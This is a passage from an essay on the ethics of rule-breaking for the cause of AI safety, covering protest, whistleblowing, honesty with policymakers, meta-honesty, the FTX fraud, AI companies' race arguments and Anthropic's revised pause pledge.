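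Nonviolent protest can also disappoint people who expect quick results. Sam Kirchner, who gave up on nonviolence in November 2025, was the other defendant in the case over the 2024 blockades. Stop AI warned the police about him, which is some evidence that the group took its own rules seriously.

Openness does much less to excuse graver acts. An assassin who waits beside the body to be arrested has been honest about what he did, but if he was wrong, no one can undo the killing. By contrast, a court can release a protester if it later decides that she was right.

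### Employees who reveal secrets

Whistleblowers may act in secret and still help the public judge a danger. An employee who anonymously sends a regulator the results of a failed safety test hides her name but gives others information they need. She may also be breaking a promise of confidentiality, in which case the company can fairly object that it trusted her.

In *Business Ethics* (1982), the philosopher Richard De George proposed that an employee may go public if her company's product threatens serious harm, she has told her superior, and she has exhausted the channels inside the company. She has a duty to go public only if she also has documents that would convince an impartial person and good reason to think that doing so will work. These conditions suit AI companies fairly well, though an employee who fears an imminent release may not have time to try every internal channel.

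A promise made under pressure deserves less respect than one made freely. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused, although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth, and so remained free to speak without breaking a promise. OpenAI later said it wouldn't take back anyone's shares and released former employees from the agreements. An employee who signed had a better excuse for speaking out than one who had freely agreed to protect trade secrets.

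High stakes can also be a reason to reveal less. Suppose an engineer discovers that her company has released a model that explains how to make a biological weapon. She needs to tell a regulator that the model failed its tests, but publishing the instructions would make nobody safer, and publishing the model's weights would let anyone remove its safeguards. If she believes that AI could kill everyone, she should be more careful than an ordinary whistleblower about what she reveals.

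If managers expect safety researchers to leak, they may stop telling them about problems. This danger is smaller if everyone knows the exceptions to confidentiality beforehand. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to let staff report risks anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and not to punish people who went public after those channels failed. A 2025 California law protects some safety staff at the largest developers if they report a catastrophic risk to the authorities or to somebody responsible inside the company. A company that hires these staff knows they haven't promised to keep everything secret. The law doesn't cover leaks to newspapers, so an employee who leaks to one needs a good reason for not going to the authorities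 first.

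## May one lie, break promises or commit fraud for the cause?

Many people who fear AI will be tempted to mislead someone, though most will never be tempted to hurt anyone. A campaigner with ten minutes to speak to a senator must decide how much of what she believes to tell him. An engineer at an AI company must decide whether to keep building something he thinks might kill everybody. Such cases are easier to study than violence because the people involved have explained themselves at length. One such case, the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led to a criminal trial.

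### Does exaggeration work?

Suppose an adviser believes there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone, and knows that the senator she advises ignores any risk below 50%. If she says 50%, he may back a law that she thinks would save lives. Nobody can check her figure, so he will probably never find out that she lied.

But the senator knows that advisers want things from him. Suppose that one new AI model in ten is dangerous. An honest adviser raises the alarm about 90% of the dangerous models and 5% of the safe ones. When she raises it, there is a 67% chance that the model is dangerous. An adviser who exaggerates for the cause raises the alarm about every dangerous model and half of the safe ones, so when she raises it, the chance is only 18%. Her exaggeration works only while the senator thinks she is honest, and once he suspects her, he may start to discount honest advisers too.

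In a milder case, Anthony Fauci, the US government's best-known adviser on Covid-19, told the *New York Times* in December 2020 that he had been raising his public estimates of how many people needed to be immune. He said this was partly because of new science and partly because polls suggested that the country was ready to hear what he really thought. His earlier, lower figures may have kept some people from giving up on vaccination, though nobody can measure that. His opponents were still citing the admission years later as a reason to doubt him.

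Lying also does harm even when it is never discovered. The essay *Let the lie come into the world* argues that lying is a poor strategy even on Machiavellian grounds. It also describes someone who robs a bank, gives the money to a friend and tells him it came from a poker game. The friend may be better off, but if he objects to taking stolen money, the lie has denied him the chance to refuse it. Likewise, the senator might have decided that new medicines were worth a 10% risk, and the adviser's lie takes that decision away from him.

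Someone suggested in a discussion of *A Dissent on Honesty* that the best standard of honesty might be higher or lower than the one most people keep, and that only a serious look at the payoffs could settle it. The reply was that people who want to spread the truth about AI risk have obvious reasons to lean towards telling it. This is right about campaigners who need the public to understand the danger. But a lobbyist who needs only one vote before the summer recess has less to lose by lying, which is one reason not to let each person calculate their own standard.

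### Being honest about when you would lie

Most people who value honesty would still lie to the Gestapo about a family hidden in the attic. Yudkowsky's *Meta-Honesty* (2018) proposes a rule meant to allow this without permitting people to lie whenever lying seems important.

For years his own rule had been never to say anything literally false. He came to think it a shaky foundation, because he would break it to protect the family in the attic. He also thought it unfair to recommend, since only people who are quick with words can get through a day without saying "Fine" when they aren't. The reply *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful* also points out that ordinary language is so ambiguous that it is often unclear what counts as literally false.

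Refusing to answer doesn't solve the problem either. If you say "I can neither confirm nor deny where I was last night" only when you were hiding a fugitive, you give yourself away. To avoid that, you would have to say it after every quiet evening at home as well. A fixed refusal works for a narrow subject, such as which of a navy's submarines carry nuclear weapons, but nobody can refuse to answer questions about everything they do.

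Under Yudkowsky's replacement, a person should not lie when a normal, highly honest person wouldn't, and should answer with complete honesty when asked in what circumstances they would lie. For example, he would lie to protect someone whose life or freedom was at stake, but not to hide a secret date. In that case he would just say that he couldn't tell you where he had been. He also considers whether he would lie to conceal a bank robbery if he had committed one during a temporary breakdown. After some agonising, he says that he might hide it, but that he would tell anyone whose dealings with him depended on his never having such breakdowns.

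People mustn't try to extract secrets by asking when someone would lie. If a friend suspects you of hiding a fugitive, she shouldn't ask whether you would lie about hiding one. If she does, you should decline to answer, whether or not you are hiding someone.

Under this rule, the senator can ask his adviser, "Would you exaggerate to me if you thought it would save the world?" If she would, she has to say so, and he will stop listening. This is the opposite of Sidgwick's secret exceptions, because a meta-honest person may make only exceptions that she would defend in public. Lying to the Gestapo easily passes that test, but deceiving a legislator about the evidence for a law fails it, because the deception would stop working once she defended it in public.

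Yudkowsky worries that readers will hear only that they may lie as long as they would admit it. He insists that the rule is "not an escape hatch" and that a lie should be defensible even to someone who has never heard of meta-honesty. He also fears that the rule may be too subtle to become part of a culture, and offers to withdraw it if it turns out badly.

Someone who would lie to save the world might also lie about whether she would, so Yudkowsky requires people to be honest, without exception, about when they would lie. He says he is willing to lose out in the very rare cases where that would be a mistake. The core of his rule is still an ethical injunction, but it now covers what people say about their lying rather than every lie.

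### Is it lying to say less than you believe?

In AI policy, people argue less about false statements than about silence. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour (2023) describe a line of reasoning they kept encountering among people who work on AI safety. These people think it would be best to stop progress towards human-level AI, but that this is infeasible. They believe an adviser who calls for it will look extreme, and nobody will listen to her feasible proposals. So she avoids outright lies but is "tactical" about what she says.

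In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Leahy and Alfour call hiding one's real views on AI for tactical reasons lying, because it predictably leads people to believe something false. They also think it is self-defeating, because each person who keeps quiet makes the next person who speaks up look more isolated. They say they have often heard that they are a minority even among people worried about AI. Their main example was the responsible scaling policy, under which a company promises to add safeguards as its models become more capable. They complained that many people praised these policies in public while privately believing that all progress toward more capable models should stop. They think people should be honest even when they believe honesty makes doom more likely, because tactical speech has more unintended consequences than people expect and followers copy their leaders.

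The essay is least convincing when it attributes beliefs to other people. It singled out Paul Christiano for "the loudest silence", and he replied that he had never hidden his views and often said that slower development would be safer. Another critic pointed out that many of the people it accused thought well-enforced scaling policies could bring the risk below 10%, so they weren't hiding a belief that only a halt would be enough. Others disliked the word "lying". One said that someone who prefers a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15, provided she doesn't hide her preference when asked.

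That objection is sound, but it doesn't cover every case. One commenter, who had talked to many people in AI policy, said they commonly argue for regulation by warning that AI could help someone make a biological weapon. They do believe this, but they worry more about AI taking over, which they leave out because it sounds like science fiction. The commenter didn't consider this omission a lie, but thought it would be a lie to understate the fear if someone asked about it directly.

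One person who replied thought Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, had misrepresented his beliefs at a Senate hearing. When the chairman asked how great a risk human-like AI posed, Matheny said that he didn't know and that it was a really difficult question, and recommended audits and controls on computing power. Another person thought it a stretch to call "I don't know" a lie. Experts disagree so widely about the risk that the answer may simply be true. But a person who privately has a rough figure in mind could give it and say how unsure he is.

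The best case for tact is that an audience can absorb only so much, and that a bad messenger does lasting damage. Congressional staff are overwhelmed with proposals and judge many of them by who else supports them. If enthusiastic amateurs arrive first and talk about the end of the world, the staff may politely dismiss them, and an experienced group that brings a similar bill six months later will have to overcome that bad impression. A tactful adviser also starts from what her listener already cares about, as a good teacher does. None of this requires deception, and she may reasonably think a modest law this year will do more good than a frank conversation that ends the relationship.

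Leahy and Alfour's supporters can reply that if everybody reasons this way, the officials who could act never get a serious warning. *Deep Honesty* adds that tactical speakers rarely find out what they lose, because capable listeners notice that somebody is managing them, say nothing, and go elsewhere. Listeners may also judge silence more harshly than speakers do. *Meta-Honesty* cites seven experiments on well-meant deception, with 3,883 participants. People who had something awkward to communicate often thought it more ethical to leave it out than to tell a kind lie, while the people on the receiving end often thought the reverse. *On Lies and Liars*, a follow-up to the 2023 essay, reports that one defender of omissions argued that they aren't lies because witnesses have to swear separately to tell "the whole truth". But the oath seems to show that courts know how badly half the truth can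 mislead.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, chose to be blunt. In its *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, it says it wants governments to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide, and it rejects well-meaning advice to be more diplomatic. It gives three reasons. First, many other groups already take the pragmatic approach, and some of their staff privately agree with MIRI. Second, audiences are tired of political speech and can tell when someone is manipulating them. The most important reason is that no one will pass a law this drastic without understanding why it is needed. MIRI accepts that some people may take it less seriously or stop inviting it.

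Its third reason is the most important, but it doesn't apply to everyone. A group that wants a reporting requirement can get support from people who have never thought about extinction, but a worldwide shutdown would require such large sacrifices that only people who believed in the danger would comply. MIRI also admits that it can't easily measure whether its methods work. A candid speaker can also be wrong. One reader praised the strategy's honesty but said he put the risk below 20%, while MIRI's staff seemed to put it above 80%. He also said their arguments made no testable predictions.

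Withholding dangerous information is different from deceiving people. A researcher who discovers how to strip the safeguards from an AI model can say, "There is a serious flaw, and I won't explain how to exploit it." Her listeners then know what kind of thing she is keeping back and why. If she says instead that the model has no flaw, they will go on using it. The test is whether people end up with a false picture of the danger. An adviser who talks only about biological weapons is therefore closer to deceiving people than a researcher who openly withholds the details.

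The record on honesty therefore partly supports the injunction. There are good reasons to think that lying for the cause would backfire, and people on every side of the dispute over tact condemn a false answer to a direct question. Cases of true but incomplete messages don't count for or against the injunction, because people disagree too much about whether such messages break any ordinary rule.

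### FTX

Fraud breaks an ordinary moral rule. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was one of the largest donors to effective altruism, including to work on AI safety. As a student he had met the philosopher William MacAskill, who suggested that he could do a lot of good by taking a well-paid job and giving the money away. When FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their money in November 2022, the exchange couldn't pay them, because Bankman-Fried had passed billions of dollars of it to his hedge fund, Alameda Research.

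FTX customers lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion, according to the Associated Press's *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried’s fraud conviction* (2026). In November 2023 a jury convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts of fraud, conspiracy and money laundering. In March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11 billion. An appeals court unanimously upheld the conviction on 12 June 2026. On 10 September he asked the US Supreme Court to hear his case, and it is likely to decide later this year whether it will. He has also asked President Trump for a pardon.

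Bankman-Fried says he never stole anything. He argues in his Supreme Court petition that FTX was only short of ready cash and "there were always more than enough assets available to repay customers", as reported in The Block's *Sam Bankman-Fried asks Supreme Court to overturn fraud conviction* (2026). Many groups of customers have recovered the full November 2022 value of their holdings, according to Exame's *Magnata fundador da FTX pede que Suprema Corte dos EUA revise* (2026), though customers who had owned bitcoin missed the large rise in its price after that. The appeals court held that the availability of assets to repay customers made no difference. It said customers "were defrauded as soon as Bankman-Fried transferred their money to Alameda", however strongly he believed that he might return it, as quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *Sam Bankman-Fried loses bid to overturn crypto fraud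 conviction*. The court relied on *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), in which the Supreme Court held that a person can commit wire fraud without intending to leave the victim poorer.

The ruling fits a common moral judgement. A neighbour who takes your savings and bets them at the racetrack has wronged you, even if he wins and returns the money with interest. Some of the money for FTX's repayments came from a similarly lucky bet. Bankman-Fried had put $500 million into the AI company Anthropic without asking FTX's customers whether they wanted to take that risk. After the collapse, the administrators sold the stake for about $1.3 billion.

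### Did altruism cause the fraud?

Bankman-Fried had spoken openly about his appetite for risk. In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked whether he would play a game with a 51% chance of doubling the Earth and a 49% chance of making it all disappear. Bankman-Fried said he would, as long as the second Earth really added to the total value, and he stood by this when Cowen asked about playing repeatedly. Each round multiplies the expected value by 1.02. After ten rounds the expected value is 22% higher than at the start, but there is a 99.9% chance that nothing is left.

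Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and was for a time Sam Bankman-Fried's girlfriend, pleaded guilty and testified against him. She told the jury that he called himself a utilitarian and thought utilitarian justifications for rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" didn't work. She said the only rule that mattered to him was to do whatever produced the most utility. If she was telling the truth, he had considered something like an ethical injunction and rejected it.

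The evidence on the other side is also strong. A few days after the collapse, the journalist Kelsey Piper asked him by message whether his talk of ethics had mostly been a front. He said this wasn't all of it, but it was a lot. He later said he had meant the way companies advertise their good works. The appeals court found that he had used FTX as a "personal piggy bank" to pay for property, political donations and investments. Bernie Madoff ran a much longer fraud without any philosophy to guide him, and other cryptocurrency exchanges have lost their customers' money before and since.

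MacAskill doubts that Bankman-Fried calculated that fraud would do the most good. He has pointed to research suggesting that white-collar criminals seldom weigh costs and benefits and often drift into crime without thinking much about the victims. That explanation is plausible and fits the chaos of FTX's accounts. But altruism could still have contributed, because a man who has told himself for years that his money will save lives may find it easier to drift into crime and avoid looking at the accounts.

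Altruism has played almost no part in Bankman-Fried's defence. He denies that he committed fraud, so he has never argued that a good cause justified it. Judge Kaplan said at the sentencing that Bankman-Fried had known it was wrong and had "made a very bad bet about the likelihood of getting caught". A simple consequentialist could agree that the bet was bad and conclude that the next fraud should be better hidden.

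Leading effective altruists tried to rule out that conclusion. On 10 November 2022, while customers were still trying to withdraw their money, Evan Hubinger published a post arguing that fraud in the service of effective altruism is unacceptable and that even a committed consequentialist should adopt a firm policy against it, much as the trust argument recommends. The next day MacAskill wrote that if those involved had committed fraud, they had entirely abandoned the movement's principles. He pointed to his book *What We Owe the Future*, where he had written that naive calculations in favour of a harmful act are almost never correct in practice. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the movement's largest foundation, had warned two months before the collapse that trying to maximise any one thing is dangerous, and that effective altruism works best when people hold it with moderation. After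 the collapse he said that he disliked reasoning in which the end justifies the means.

These statements seem to have been sincere, but they didn't prevent the fraud. *TIME* reported in 2023 that people who had left Alameda in 2018 warned several of the movement's leaders, including MacAskill, about how Bankman-Fried did business. The warnings didn't describe the later fraud. Still, a movement that forbids its members to cheat also needs someone to check that its biggest donor follows the rule.

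The damage to trust was limited. In surveys by the research group Rethink Priorities, effective altruists' satisfaction with their community fell by roughly half a point to a point on a ten-point scale. Most still trusted the movement's organisations, but over 30% said they had substantially lost trust in its public figures or leadership. The general public hardly connected the two, mainly because few people had heard of effective altruism. The surveys could have missed the angriest members, since some had presumably left.

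FTX is the best-documented case in favour of the injunction. If Ellison is right about Bankman-Fried's reasoning, a clever man decided that the rule against stealing didn't bind him, misjudged the risk and badly hurt the causes he meant to help. If his altruism was mostly a front, the case is weaker evidence about idealists who break rules, though it still gives their allies a reason not to excuse someone because of the good he promises to do. Either way, we can't infer from this one case how often such frauds fail, because a fraud that funded good work and was never discovered wouldn't appear in the record.

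### "If we don't build it, somebody else will"

The leaders of several AI companies have said that their product could cause a catastrophe. They usually justify building it by saying that others would build it without them. Anthropic's constitution for Claude calls this "a calculated bet". Anthropic thinks that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave it to those who care less. It also says that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI more cautiously, which is close to the admission Leahy and Alfour demanded from AI companies in 2023.

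Suppose, using invented numbers, that the existing companies would build a superhuman AI with a 20% chance of catastrophe. If a more careful company joins them, with a 30% chance of finishing first and a 10% risk from its own AI, the overall risk falls to 17% (0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 10%). But a new competitor may also make every company hurry. If that adds three percentage points to each company's risk, the overall risk is back to 20%, and if it adds five, the overall risk rises to 22%, so the careful company has made a catastrophe more likely.

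The argument resembles other emergency exceptions. People use it to defend a normally reckless act on the grounds that a catastrophe is coming anyway and this actor is better placed than others to prevent it. The actor also gains money, influence and interesting work, just as Yudkowsky's revolutionary gains the tyrant's palace. Every company can make the same argument about its rivals. When the British Parliament debated the slave trade in 1792, defenders of the trade warned that other nations would take over whatever Britain gave up. William Pitt replied that if every nation waited for all the others, nobody would stop.

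In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, a series of posts critical of Anthropic, Samin thinks AI is a poor match for the nuclear weapons it is often compared with, which governments also built because they feared an enemy would. A country that faces a nuclear-armed enemy wants its own bomb for protection, and once both have bombs, neither wants to use them. An AI company gains by going further than its rivals, so companies give up caution as their rivals progress. He calls this a race to the bottom in which companies risk everybody's life for money.

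Unlike a saboteur, the companies can rightly reply that building AI is lawful and that no ordinary moral rule forbids making a product one sincerely believes can be made safe. They also aren't asking for an exception to the rules on killing, theft or fraud. They work under their own names, and a legislature can stop them at any time.

However, another ordinary moral rule is that you shouldn't endanger other people without their agreement, and a legal act can still break it. A factory that dumped a new poison in a river before any law banned it would still wrong the people downstream. Whether AI companies are breaking this rule depends on how great the danger is and whether their presence increases it, and experts disagree about both.

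### A pledge to pause

Anthropic once made something close to a promise. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, it committed to pause the training of more powerful models if it couldn't meet the safety standards they required. Even then, it said that if a reckless actor such as a rogue state were about to cause a global catastrophe, the company could imagine loosening its restrictions after consulting governments and making its case in public.

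In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge. It no longer promises to pause on its own when its safeguards fall short, unless it has a significant lead over its competitors. Instead, it has committed to publishing regular reports on the risks of its models and a plan for reducing them. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that stopping training while competitors raced ahead wouldn't help anyone. The company argues that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful will set the pace. Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic by then, worked on the change and defended it in public.

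Critics could point out that a pledge to pause matters most when pausing would set a developer back the most, which is when rivals are close behind. Chris Painter of METR, a research group that measures what AI models can do, worried that without fixed thresholds the danger might grow gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm. Leahy and Alfour had complained in 2023 that such policies made continued development look acceptable. For them, the change meant that the public had accepted the development and then lost the safeguard.

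It is debatable whether Anthropic broke a promise. It had always said that it might revise the policy, and it announced the revision openly, so nobody who read the document closely could claim to have been deceived. Someone who tells a friend "I'll be there unless my plans change" hasn't lied if the plans change. But some people took jobs at Anthropic because of the pledge, and it helped persuade others that companies could regulate themselves. The company resembles Parfit's hitchhiker, who benefits from his promise before he has to keep it. Gauthier's criterion might release Anthropic from the pledge if keeping it would leave the world worse off than if the company had never made one, but Anthropic itself decides whether the criterion applies, and it would lose out by pausing.

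The case bears on the injunction because it shows how easily a commitment with an exception can turn into one with a larger exception. Whether abandoning the pledge did harm depends on whether a lone pause would have slowed anyone else down, which nobody has tested.

### Taking a harmful job

An engineer who works for such a company faces the same question on a smaller scale. Bernard Williams described a similar case in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, a chemist with a family to support, can't find work. Someone offers him a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to a keener man who will advance the research faster. A utilitarian would tell George to take it. Williams objected that George's opposition to such weapons is part of who he is, and that he can't be expected to drop it whenever other people's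 plans make that useful.

Samin says dozens of people at Anthropic are in George's position. They work on making its AI more capable because they think it is good for Anthropic to be at the front, though they wouldn't do the same work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. He thinks they are mistaken.

80,000 Hours, a careers charity that MacAskill co-founded, once held up Bankman-Fried as a model of someone earning money to give away. It concludes that in the vast majority of cases it is a mistake to take a job whose direct effects are seriously harmful, even if the overall benefits seem greater. It argues that people tend to overrate the good they will do with the salary or the influence, and that they may damage their own character and the reputation of their cause. They might also be wrong to think that benefits can make up for harm.

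It has recommended some jobs at AI companies, particularly in safety and security, so it doesn't treat all work there as forbidden. It urges more caution about jobs that mainly make AI more powerful. It asked people who knew the field whether someone worried about AI should take such jobs, and they disagreed with one another.

If the job is harmful, "someone else would do it" is a weak excuse. George's refusal might delay the laboratory by a few months or make its managers pay more for the next chemist, and other chemists might notice it. If he accepts, he will have to judge each year whether he is still slowing the work down, while relying on the laboratory's salary to pay his mortgage. But the job may not be harmful. An engineer who makes an AI model more reliable could be making it safer, more profitable or both. Neither outsiders nor the engineer can yet say which effect is larger, so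 his case is too disputed to count as evidence about what happens when people break moral rules. The engineer would do well to decide before he starts what would make him resign, and to tell a friend who doesn't work there.
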